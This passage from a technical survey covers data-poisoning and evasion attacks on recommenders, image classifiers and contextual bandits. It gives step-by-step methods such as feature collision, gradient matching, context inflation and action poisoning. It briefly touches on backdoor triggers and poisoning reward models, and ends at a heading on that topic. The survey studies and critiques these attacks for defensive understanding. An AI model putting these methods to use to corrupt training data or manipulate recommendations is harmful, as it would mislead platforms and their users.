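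RAGAN has two further components that the attacker trains. One is a stand-in for a recommender that uses reviews, and it estimates how well the fake profiles will promote the target. The other is trained to distinguish fake profiles from real ones. The attacker uses both at once to improve the profiles. He has only part of the site's ratings and reviews and knows nothing about its model, but he can collect product titles, descriptions and pictures from public pages.

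Yang and colleagues report that RAGAN promotes items better than earlier attacks and is harder to detect. Their earlier method wrote reviews with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and they found that repetition and factual errors showed that the reviews were fake. Today's models write far better. Fluent reviews also affect the real customers who read them, which makes it harder to tell whether an item's extra sales came from the recommender or from the reviews.

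### Changing real users' histories

*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes CREAT, an attack that replaces items in real users' histories instead of adding fake users. CREAT targets sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. When such a model trains on a user's history, the same item can be the label at one step and part of the input at a later step, so swapping in the attacker's target item changes both labels and inputs.

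The attack uses reinforcement learning to decide where to make the swap. The program earns a reward for placing the target next to dissimilar items and for varying the kinds of items around it, so that the recommender learns to suggest the target after many different patterns of behaviour. In a second stage, the program must also keep the altered history close to the original, as measured by the recommender's internal representations of both. The attacker either knows the recommender's design or has built a good copy by querying it.

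According to the extended version, *Potent but Stealthy* (2025), the attacker can alter 10% of all histories in the tests, and can replace at most two items in each MovieLens history and one in each history from Amazon's beauty section. These are the shares of users who then had the target in their top ten, for items of medium popularity:

| | NARM | BERT4Rec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 1.7% → 14.3% | 1.3% → 14.9% |
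| Amazon Beauty | 0.3% → 15.0% | 0% → 26.0% |
| MovieLens-20M | 2.2% → 30.4% | 0.5% → 26.3% |

NARM and BERT4Rec are sequential neural networks. The claim by Su and colleagues that CREAT beats every competing attack by more than 20% does not hold everywhere. On MovieLens-20M with BERT4Rec, a crude attack that surrounds the target with popular items reached 24.3%. Su and colleagues also tested CREAT with each part removed in turn, but their figures for the complete attack in that test do not match those in their main results, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

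Su and colleagues chose this approach because they consider large numbers of fake accounts impractical, but 10% of real histories is also a lot to control. On MovieLens-1M, that means 604 people, whereas Fang and colleagues used 58 fake accounts on a larger set of users. The usual method is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send clicks to another site where the visitor is logged in. Huang and colleagues note that this is hard to do on a large scale.

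The attack is also easier to detect than the paper suggests. Each altered history may look normal, but the target's interaction total does not. In the beauty data, an average item has about 17 interactions, and the attacker can add up to 2,236. A site that monitored sudden rises in popularity would easily notice this.

The next table shows one test from each of the four papers that report numbers. The recommendation lists differ in length, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

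| | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | Real users who saw the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues, Yelp | All ratings, the model and its settings | 58 fake accounts | About 2,600 of 11,534 |
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | All ratings and the network's design | About 300 fake accounts | About 60 of 6,000 |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books | Half of the users' records, but not the model | 10 fake accounts | About 8 of 1,050 |
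| Su and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | The model or a close copy | Up to two items in each of 604 real histories | About 900 of 6,040 |

### What has happened on real platforms?

Researchers have run a few attacks on live sites. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues used cross-site request forgery to inject actions into users' histories on YouTube, Google and Amazon, and all three were vulnerable. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) attacked sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp with fake visits that linked one item to another, which affects lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed". These experiments matter because the researchers knew exactly what they had injected and could check what the site then recommended. But the platforms have had about a decade to change their systems.

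Most other evidence covers only fake engagement. Yang and colleagues mention that Amazon, Sony and eBay have all reported shilling attacks. These reports show that people attempt such attacks, but not how much the attacks changed recommendations.

In September 2024, US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to play AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. Streaming services pay by the number of plays, so this scheme would make money even if the songs were never recommended to a real listener. The prosecutors alleged that he spread the plays over thousands of songs to avoid attention, whereas someone trying to push a song up the recommendations would have concentrated the plays on that song.

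In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the authorities released intelligence reports about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had come first. The European Commission then opened formal proceedings against TikTok, partly out of concern that coordinated or automated accounts might exploit its recommender, though opening proceedings does not establish that they did.

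Proving that thousands of accounts were fake would not show that they changed what TikTok recommended. Paid influencers and genuine supporters can also make a video spread, and a recommender that responds to real interest will then show it to more people. To separate these causes, someone would have to retrain the recommender without the fake accounts' records and count how often it still recommended the same videos. Researchers routinely make this comparison in laboratory studies because they have all the data. For a commercial platform, only the company or an investigator with access to its records and models could do it.

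## How can correctly labelled examples poison a classifier?

In the attacks on rating-based recommenders, the attacker chose the contents of the corrupted records. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a chosen input even when an honest person labels every example, but he needs some influence over which correctly labelled examples the classifier learns from.

Suppose a spam filter gives each email a score between 0 and 1, and the emails above 0.50 really are spam. The filter was trained on a genuine email at 0.40 and a spam email at 0.60, so it sets its cutoff halfway between them, at 0.50. It correctly blocks a spam email at 0.52. Now the attacker sends a harmless email that scores 0.49, and someone correctly labels it as genuine. The cutoff moves to 0.545, and the filter lets the spam at 0.52 through.

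This attacker can't move the line outside the gap between 0.40 and 0.60, so more genuine data near the line leaves him less room. He usually has much more room against a neural network, because its decisions depend on thousands of numbers instead of one.

### Feature collision

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called the picture's features, and the last layer uses weighted sums of them to choose a class. In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi and colleagues make two different pictures have nearly the same features.

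The attacker chooses a target $t$, the picture he wants the classifier to get wrong, and a base image $b$ from the class he wants the target to end up in. He then looks for the poison

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features for picture $x$. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's. The second is small when its pixels are close to the base image's, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. If the target is a fish and the base is a dog, the poison still looks like the dog, so an honest person labels it "dog". To the network's last layer, it is almost identical to the fish.

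To make the poisoned image, the attacker starts with the picture of the dog and repeats two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the fish's, and the second blends the image back towards the original picture.

A network that has not trained on the poison would call it a fish. Once the poison is in the training set with the label "dog", retraining has to change the last layer's weights $w$ until the poison falls on the dog side of the boundary. The target's score can differ from the poison's by at most

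$$|w^\top f(t) - w^\top f(p)| \le \|w\|_2\, \|f(t) - f(p)\|_2,$$

so if the features are close enough, the target crosses the boundary too. The target is not in the training set, so its own label cannot pull the boundary back.

### One poison against a frozen network

The attack works best when the victim takes a network that someone else has trained and retrains only its last layer. This common form of transfer learning suits people with little data of their own. Many of them start from the same few public networks, so an attacker can often get the feature extractor, which is everything below the last layer.

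Shafahi and colleagues tested this with InceptionV3, a public network, and 900 training pictures each of dogs and fish. For each of 1,099 test pictures, they added one poison targeting that picture to the training set and retrained the network's last layer. All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The retrained network's median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while its accuracy on the test pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first pass through the data.

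Koh and Liang had succeeded in 57% of cases on the same task in *Understanding Black-Box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They estimated how a slight change to a training picture would change the trained model, the approach Fang and colleagues later used on Yelp ratings. Feature collision still succeeded every time under Koh and Liang's limit of changing each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 255, so larger changes to the pictures do not explain the difference.

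The task was unusually easy for the attacker, though. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 training pictures. With more weights than pictures, and no duplicates, it could fit every label exactly, so fitting the poison's label didn't require misclassifying the genuine fish nearby. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success isn't generally possible in transfer learning.

### Retraining every layer

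A single poison fails when the victim retrains all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, using a small network already trained on those pictures. Before retraining, the features of the poison, a frog, matched those of the target, an aeroplane. Retraining hardly moved the final boundary, but it changed the early layers so that the poison was back among the other frogs while the target stayed among the aeroplanes.

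To get round this, the attacker blends the target into each base image at 30% opacity before optimising the poison, and makes about 50 poisons from different base images. To separate the target from all the poisons, the network would have to find features that distinguish it from 50 different pictures that each contain a trace of it. In the successful attacks, retraining instead moved the target's features in among those of the poisons' class.

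With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Each such success rate comes from only 30 trials. For aeroplanes and frogs the rate was 53%, rising to 70% when the attacker picked the aeroplanes that the network classified with the least confidence. The attack needed the optimisation, the overlay and the variety of base images to work reliably.

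### Networks trained from scratch

Feature collision assumes that the feature extractor already exists when the poison is added and changes little afterwards. A victim who trains a network from random starting weights has no such extractor. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) returned to the two-level problem that Bo Li and colleagues had set up for matrix factorisation. In this problem, the attacker looks for poisons that make the victim's ordinary training produce the error the attacker wants.

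Solving this exactly for a deep network would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through the whole of training, so MetaPoison looks only two training steps ahead. The attacker trains 24 networks of his own and keeps them at different stages of training. For each one, he simulates two steps on data that include the poisons, then measures how close the network is to misclassifying the target. He adjusts the pixels to improve the average result and repeats this 60 times. He uses many networks at different stages because he doesn't know the victim's starting weights or when each poison will come up in training.

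With 500 poisons, 1% of CIFAR-10, MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. MetaPoison also worked when the attacker guessed the network's design wrong. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other designs. Huang and colleagues then uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training method. With 250 poisons, they report a success rate of more than 15%, based on only 20 trained models.

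Making 500 poisons took about six hours on a graphics processor, and the cost grows with the size of the dataset. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method, gradient matching. An attacker who controlled labels could simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label. Each time that record came up, training would shift the network's weights in a particular direction, given by the gradient of the error. The attacker cannot add that record, so he alters $P$ correctly labelled pictures until their combined effect on the weights is similar:

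$$\nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is its error on a picture with a given label, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the false label the attacker wants on the target $x_t$, and $\Delta_i$ is his change to picture $i$, whose true label is $y_i$. In practice he matches only the direction, using one trained network of his own. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the direction of training stays aligned with the one he wants, and each step is small enough, ordinary training also lowers the attacker's error. But nothing guarantees that a match found on one trained network will last throughout another's training.

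Gradient matching was the first attack of this kind to work on networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 classes. The attacker changed only 0.1% of the pictures, but they all came from one class. Because the classes are similar in size, 0.1% of the pictures is about one whole class, so the attacker had to alter nearly every Labrador picture in the training set to make a network label one otter a Labrador.

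### How many of these attacks survive a standard test?

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created the original experiments and then changed one condition at a time. Their version of the full-retraining test was more favorable to feature collision than the original, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time. Almost every change sharply reduced that success rate.

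| Test condition | Success of feature collision |
| --- | --- |
| Original set-up, re-created | 92% |
| More usual training method, with random crops and flips | 51% |
| Feature extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% |
| No pixel changed by more than 8 out of 255 | 7% |
| Target picture flipped left to right | 7% |
| More modern network (ResNet-18) | 4% |
| Attacker makes the poisons on a different network from the victim's | 4% |

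The victim in the last row was a ResNet-18, and the attack managed only 4% against that network in the row above. The last row therefore may not show how much the attacker loses by not knowing the network.

Testing the attack on a mirror image of the target matters for physical objects, because an attacker who wants a camera system to miss his car cannot know exactly which picture the camera will take. An attack that fails on the mirror image will probably also fail on a photograph from another angle.

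The limit on pixel changes affects whether a poison can be called "clean". Some of the original poisons were visibly damaged, including a cat that had become unrecognisable, and an honest labeller might have thrown such pictures out. People are poor at spotting small changes, however. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that had altered pictures and true labels.

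Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a standard benchmark with randomly chosen targets and a limit of 8 out of 255 on the change to each pixel. It includes Bullseye Polytope, a later attack related to feature collision. The attacker arranges the features of several poisons around the target's features, instead of placing each poison's features on top of them. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. A boundary that puts every poison on the dog side therefore puts the target there too, even if no single poison is very close to it.

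Han and colleagues followed the same protocol in 2026, with 20 trials per setting and pixel limits of 8, 16 and 22. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with no defence.

| | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, last layer retrained, attacker has the extractor | 22% | 85% | not tested |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, last layer retrained, attacker has a different network | 7% | 8.5% | not tested |
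| Schwarzschild and colleagues, trained from scratch | 1.3% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Han and colleagues, last layer retrained, attacker has the extractor | 15–35% | 95–100% | not tested |
| Han and colleagues, trained from scratch | not tested | not tested | 75–100% |

Gradient matching did much better in 2026 than in the original benchmark. It succeeded in 75% of trials even at the pixel limit of 8, so the larger limits don't fully explain the improvement. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged their 26% over three network designs, two of which the attacker had not used to make the poisons. Han and colleagues attacked only ResNet-18, and their attacker knew the design. This difference probably explains part of the gap. The margin of error is also wide because there were only 20 trials.

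The number of poisons also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues' last-layer tests used 25 poisons among 2,500 training pictures. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials when the attacker had the extractor. Without it, the rate was 17%, or 69% if the attacker made the poisons on several networks at once. But each class had only 250 pictures and all the poisons came from one class, so the attacker supplied that entire class.

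No attack does well in every setting. Bullseye Polytope almost never worked from scratch on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, it succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials in the original benchmark and 30% in Han and colleagues' test. Neither group tested MetaPoison, so its success rates of 40% to 90% still come only from its designers.

### Can a learner protect itself if every label is true?

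The usual guarantees of learning theory assume that examples are drawn independently from one source, so correct labels alone do not ensure that they hold. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, points out that a clean-label attacker breaks this assumption without changing any labels.

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) modelled this as a game in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In each round, the learner receives either a genuine input or one the attacker chose, without being told which. It predicts one of two labels or abstains, then learns the true label. The attacker may insert any number of inputs. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was genuine.

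Abstaining helps because the learner can decline to guess when its data don't determine the answer. In the spam example, the filter would abstain on any email between 0.40 and 0.60. The attacker's email at 0.49 would only narrow that range, and the filter would still abstain on the spam at 0.52 instead of letting it through.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) settles a question that Goel and colleagues left open. If the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs, it can keep its mistakes over $T$ rounds to the order of $d \log T$ while abstaining on only two genuine inputs on average. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a filter with a single cut-off and 2,048 for a weighted sum of 2,048 features. In the second case, $d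 \log T$ is about 28,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

A bound like this is useful for overall accuracy but much less so against a targeted attack, because it limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not which ones, and the attacker needs only one specific mistake. The bound also requires that some available rule fits every true label. Heinzler analysed noisy labels, where a label may be wrong by chance, but only for cut-off rules.

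*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies targeted attacks in which the attacker sees both the training set and the target before altering a fixed share of the examples. It cites an earlier result that if this share shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, any class of rules that is learnable without an attacker remains learnable. This attacker can change labels too, so the result also covers the weaker clean-label attacker. But the result only shows that some learner can succeed with enough data, and a standard neural network trained in the usual way may not.

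### What the attacker needs instead of label control

Without false labels, an attacker relies largely on knowledge of the victim's network. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope need the feature extractor, and their success rates on CIFAR-10 fall below 10% when the attacker has the wrong one and only 25 poisons. They are therefore most dangerous to people who build on public networks. Researchers have since tried feature collision on reward models. Gradient matching needs only the network's design. MetaPoison can work without knowing the design, though at a lower success rate.

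The attacker may need to know even less if he can also alter inputs when the system is in use. In a backdoor attack, he puts a small pattern, the trigger, on some training pictures and later adds it to whatever he wants misclassified. Correct labels make this harder because, as *Checkerboard* (2026) explains, if the trigger appears only on correctly labelled dogs, the network can learn to recognise them by their ordinary features and ignore the trigger. Recent attacks overcome this. In Han and colleagues' tests, four clean-label backdoors that altered 1% of the training set caused about 90% to 94% of triggered pictures to be misclassified. One of them, Narcissus, uses no knowledge of the victim's training set beyond the class it targets. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), an attack on speech classifiers, makes its poisoned examples using a network's feature outputs but not its gradients, so an attacker may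 not always need a full copy of the model.

The attacker also needs a way to get enough examples of a single class into the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who ran that source could therefore have supplied roughly 10% of a class, the share used in the from-scratch tests on CIFAR-10. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, though, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the whole, a tenth of the share that Geiping and colleagues altered in ImageNet.

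Han and colleagues cite another route. Large web datasets such as LAION-400M list the addresses of pictures, and some of those addresses are on domains that have expired. An attacker who bought such domains could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. These would cover many subjects, so few of them might belong to the class he needs. But if nobody checks the new pictures against the old descriptions, he can put the target itself at an address whose description is wrong for it. He would then have a false label without having written it, and would not need a clean-label attack.

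## Can a recommender be poisoned when every reward it records is genuine?

A recommender can be poisoned even when every reward it records is genuine, if an attacker can falsify another part of the record. A genuine click will mislead a bandit algorithm if the site files the click under a false description of the reader, or under an article she never saw. In tests on linear bandits, with one exception, both kinds of attack made the algorithm choose the attacker's options in more than 80% of a million rounds. Both require the attacker to tamper with data inside the site or on its way there. A seller can change his own product's picture and description without that access, but most attacks of that kind change only the current ranking, not what the recommender has learned.

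### Inflating the reader's context

Garcelon and colleagues designed an attack on LinUCB that changes only contexts. As in their reward attack, the attacker sits between the reader and the site. On each visit:

1. The attacker reads the genuine context $x$ and works out which article LinUCB will choose.
2. If that article is one of his targets, he passes $x$ on unchanged. Otherwise he multiplies every number in it by a factor $c$ greater than 1.
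3. The site chooses an article for the context it received, and the reader responds to that article as usual.
4. The site stores her true reward with the false context.

The inflated context doesn't change which article the reader sees, because both parts of the UCB score grow by the same factor:

$$(cx)^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha_a\sqrt{(cx)^\top V_a^{-1}(cx)} = c\left(x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha_a\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1}x}\right).$$

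Multiplying every article's score by $c$ doesn't change the ranking, so all the harm comes from what the site learns from the stored pair. This makes the attack poisoning rather than evasion.

Suppose the context is a single number, which is 1 for every genuine reader. A good article earns an average reward of 0.8, and the attacker's target earns 0.3. Whenever the site is about to show the good article, the attacker reports a context of 4. The site still receives an average reward of 0.8, but its model treats rewards as proportional to the context, so it estimates that the article earns 0.8/4 = 0.2 per unit of context. The target's records are all genuine, so its estimate stays at about 0.3. For a reader whose context is 1, the site therefore predicts only 0.2 for the good article and ranks the target higher.

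Inflation also makes the site too confident in the false estimate. In ridge regression, a record's weight grows with the square of its context, so one visit reported at 4 shrinks the article's uncertainty bonus as much as 16 genuine visits would. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha_a = 1$ and no noise, a site that starts with no data shows the good article only six times. The sixth showing, after about 13,300 visits, leaves the article's score just below 0.30. The target's score never falls that low, so the site never shows the good article again. If the site had already collected 100 genuine records of the good article, the attacker would need 32 inflated visits to bring the article's estimate below 0.3.

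### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacker must be able to alter the context on any visit, and he needs LinUCB's current estimates to predict its next choice. He must also know some level $\nu$ that a target's reward exceeds for every reader. Garcelon and colleagues set $c = 2/\nu$. No average reward is above 1, so this cuts every rival's apparent reward to $\nu/2$ or less. They argue that an advertiser could estimate $\nu$ from earlier campaigns for the same product.

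Their proof also requires every genuine context to be shorter than $\nu L/2$, where $L$ is the maximum expected context length, and this condition is harder to meet. The threshold is 15% of $L$ for a target worth 0.3 and 5% for a target that 10% of readers click. When a context is too long, the attacker has to inflate it by a smaller factor to stay within $L$, and the proof no longer applies.

Some common ways of preparing data would undo or expose the attack. A site that rescales every context to the same length would turn the 4 back into a 1. Many linear models include a feature that is always 1, so any other value there would be an obvious error.

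Under these conditions, the number of rounds in which LinUCB chooses something other than a target grows at most as the cube of $\log T$. This bound is not very informative for runs of realistic length. For the test on Jester's joke ratings below, it comes to more than 14 million rounds in a run of one million, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

### How well it works

Garcelon and colleagues ran the attack for a million steps on the same three kinds of data as their reward attack. The attacker wanted the site to choose any of a random 30% of the arms, which is easier than promoting a single one. The table shows how often the site chose one of those arms with and without the attack.

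| | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| $\epsilon$-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

The attack almost completely failed against Thompson sampling on the synthetic data, and Garcelon and colleagues suspect the algorithm's random choices are why. The attacker may inflate the context expecting the site to choose a rival, but the site may choose a target instead. In the example above, storing the target's reward of 0.3 with a context of 4 would pull the target's estimate down towards 0.075.

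That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the same attack worked against Thompson sampling on the other two datasets. The theory doesn't cover $\epsilon$-greedy either, because $\epsilon$-greedy also chooses at random. In these tests, though, the probability of a random pick fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which gives only about 2,000 random picks in a million steps.

### Changing one reader's context to change her recommendation

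Malware on a single reader's computer lets an attacker control only her context. In Garcelon and colleagues' version of this attack, the attacker wants the site to recommend the target to her immediately, so he looks for the smallest change $y$ to her context $x^\dagger$ that gives the target the highest score at $x^\dagger + y$.

An attacker cannot always make LinUCB recommend a target article by changing the reported context. For each article, LinUCB keeps a region of weights that are consistent with its data. The attack is possible if and only if the target's region contains weights that are not a weighted average of weights from the rivals' regions. Otherwise, whatever context the attacker reports, some rival scores at least as high as the target.

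In the tests, the target was the worst arm for the chosen reader, and without an attack the site picked it less than 0.4% of the time. The attack raised this to 88.3% for LinUCB on synthetic data and to more than 99.9% on Jester and MovieLens. Against Thompson sampling, Garcelon and colleagues could solve only a simplified version of the problem, and the resulting attack had a success rate of 80% on Jester, 18% on synthetic data and 6% on MovieLens.

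This attack is mainly evasion, even though the site also trains on the false contexts, because the attacker has to falsify the context on every visit. The total change to the contexts therefore grows in proportion to the number of visits, whereas an attack that worked through learning would need fewer changes as the false records accumulated.

Telikani and Gandomi's *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2026) removed the need to know the victim's estimates. The attacker sees only the contexts and the site's choices, and trains a model to imitate those choices. He uses the model to find small changes to the contexts, and saves his limited number of attacks for rounds where they are likely to succeed and do damage. On Yelp data, the success rate was 79% against an ordinary neural UCB bandit and 53% against a version built to resist corrupted data.

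It is less clear whether this attack is evasion or poisoning. In the standard test, the attacker altered 200 of 5,000 rounds, and the site earned 673 less total reward than it would have by always making the best choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the paper's theory assumes, the altered rounds can account for at most 200 of that loss. The rest came from rounds with genuine contexts, through either ordinary exploration or lasting damage to what the site had learned, and the total does not show how much each contributed.

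The paper's lower bound on the damage doesn't resolve this. For attacked rounds, it counts a loss only when the best article's true reward exceeds the target's by more than the attacker's changes can make up. A site with accurate estimates would not choose the target in those rounds.

### Crediting a real reward to the wrong article

An attacker can also leave the context alone and change which article the reader sees. Suppose the site chooses article A, but the attacker shows the reader article B instead. She ignores B, and the site records a non-click for A. The site's description of the reader is accurate and her response is genuine, but she was responding to B. Liu and Lai (2021) call this action poisoning in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, and it works entirely through training.

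Their attacker does nothing when the site chooses the target. When the site chooses anything else, he displays the target with probability $p$ and otherwise the article with the lowest expected reward for that reader. He sets $p$ so that the average reward is slightly below the target's:

$$p\,r_{\text{target}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{worst}} = (1-\kappa)\,r_{\text{target}}.$$

Each $r$ is an expected reward for the current reader, and $\kappa$ is the fraction by which the attacker wants rivals to fall short of the target. If the target earns 0.3, the worst article earns 0.1 and $\kappa = 0.2$, he needs an average of 0.24, so he displays the target 70% of the time. Every rival then appears to earn 0.24, even one that would have earned 0.8.

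Always displaying the worst article would create a bigger gap, but the worst article can differ from reader to reader, and the recorded rewards would then no longer fit the linear model. With the mixture, every rival looks like a scaled-down copy of the target, so the site's usual regret guarantee still applies and the site chooses the target nearly all the time.

Unlike reward rewriting, this attack requires that the target not be the worst article for any reader, because a genuine reward cannot make a rival look worse than the worst article really is. The attacker could make the worst article look better by displaying a popular one whenever the site chooses it, but then readers would not see the article he wants to promote. Inflating contexts avoids this problem because it can make any positive reward look as small as the attacker likes, within the limit on their length.

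Liu and Lai count the rounds in which the attacker swaps the article. Against LinUCB, this number grows at most as $\log^2 T$ over $T$ rounds if the attacker knows every article's true weights. It grows at most as $\log^3 T$ if the attacker has to learn the weights from observed rewards, though the attacker still needs to know roughly how far the target is above the worst article. The table shows the target's share of a million rounds with ten arms, first without an attack, then with an attacker who knows the weights, and then with one who learns them.

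| | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\epsilon$-greedy | 0.2% → 98.2%, 97.3% | 0.6% → 97.2%, 93.9% | 0.3% → 98.0%, 93.5% |
| LinUCB | 0.9% → 98.1%, 91.6% | 1.7% → 91.2%, 87.5% | 1.3% → 96.9%, 88.7% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 0.5% → 98.1%, 91.8% | 1.8% → 90.8%, 86.3% | 1.0% → 95.7%, 82.5% |

Thompson sampling's random choices do not protect it here, because the attacker acts after the site has chosen. Even in the attack's least successful test, the site chose the target article 82.5% of the time. It chose other articles in the remaining 175,000 rounds, and the attacker had to intervene in most of them.

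The attacker would also need access to the link between the part of the system that chooses articles and the part that displays them. Clicks could expose him, because a click request normally identifies the article the reader clicked, while a non-click carries no such information. If the site compares the clicked article with the one it chose, it will find the mismatch unless the attacker also alters the request.

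### Sellers who change a picture

Many shops let sellers upload their own product photos, and some recommenders use those photos to decide what to show. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) distinguishes attacks that change only these images from the more common attacks on interaction data. A seller can carry out an image attack without fake purchases or access to the shop's servers.

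Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, tested such an attack on recommenders trained with Amazon data. These recommenders pass each photo through ResNet, a public image network, which turns it into a list of 2,048 features. The attacker can therefore calculate how each pixel affects each feature, but he does not know how the features affect his product's rank. He finds out by experiment:

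1. He uploads 32 slightly different versions of the photo and notes the product's rank after each one.
2. He uses the 32 results to estimate which changes to the features improve the rank. Many answers fit so few results, so he takes the smallest one.
3. He changes each pixel by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that should help.
4. He repeats this up to 20 times, which takes 640 uploads. Beyond that, plain backgrounds begin to show an unnatural texture.

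More uploads per step can make the attack less effective. With 2,048 uploads per step, the equations have a single exact solution, but it fits those photos too closely, and the attack failed.

To attack a particular shopper, the seller has to know her purchase history. He copies it to a new account and watches that account's recommendations. The table shows how often a randomly chosen product entered the shopper's top 20 after 20 steps, for one of the two recommenders tested.

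| What the attacker can see | Clothing | Electronics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole model | 91% | 60% |
| The product's predicted score | 58% | 27% |
| Its place in the full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| Only the top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

Photos barely improved the recommender's accuracy for electronics, but changing them still moved products into the top 20. The last figure for electronics is odd because the attacker did better with less information. Each figure comes from 100 shopper-product pairs, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

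Promoting a product to everyone with a single photo is much harder, because a change that raises the product in one shopper's ranking can lower it in another's. When the attacker saw only the top 1% of each ranking, the product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of users. On the clothing site, that would still be about 2,000 people.

All of this is evasion, since the recommender's parameters stayed fixed throughout. A working shop would eventually retrain on shoppers' genuine responses to the promoted product. If shoppers saw the product and ignored it, its score should fall, which could undo the attack. Cohen and colleagues' tests end before any retraining, so they don't show how long the promotion would last.

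### Recommenders that read text and images

Newer recommenders also use language models to read product descriptions. In *C3H* (2026), a seller edits one product's text and image to influence a recommender whose language model processes both. The edited image has to stay close to the original and in the same product category, and the edited description has to keep its meaning and match the image. The paper calls this an inference-time attack on a model with frozen parameters, so it is evasion too.

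Changing both text and image doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger, because separately chosen changes can work against each other (*Band Together*, 2026). For this reason, *Band Together* trains recommenders to resist evasion by using a simulated attacker that coordinates the two.

*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks through training instead. Its main target is VIP5, a recommender built on the language model T5. The attacker controls 0.1% of the accounts, about 39 of the 39,387 users in the Amazon clothing data, and can change those users' histories and the reviews and images they post.

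He first uses public models to calculate the combined text-and-image features of best-selling products in his product's category, and averages them. He then alternates between editing his product's words and its image to move its features towards that average. This resembles feature collision, except that the target is a group of popular products instead of a single picture. Finally, he inserts the product into the 39 histories and waits for the site to fine-tune its model on them.

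After fine-tuning, the product appeared in the top 20 for 72% of test users, while the recommender's general accuracy hardly changed. Guan and colleagues then added the parts of the attack one at a time:

| What the attacker changes | Users with the product in their top 5 | Top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Histories only | 1.4% | 26.7% |
| Histories and image | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Histories, image and text | 7.2% | 56.2% |
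| Histories, with image and text edited together | 11.6% | 71.7% |

The image edits may be harder to carry out than these figures suggest. The method adjusts the features that the image network produces, and the experiments use precomputed features. A real seller can only upload a picture and would still have to find one that produces the desired features.

The table also lacks the most important test for honest feedback, which is whether edited text and images can poison a recommender without false histories. Every attack in it includes such histories, which give the recommender false examples of what users choose. The edits clearly make those examples more effective. Testing the edits alone would require leaving every history genuine, retraining the model on shoppers' real responses to the edited product, and measuring the product's rank again.

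## Can human preference labels be honest and the reward model still be poisoned?

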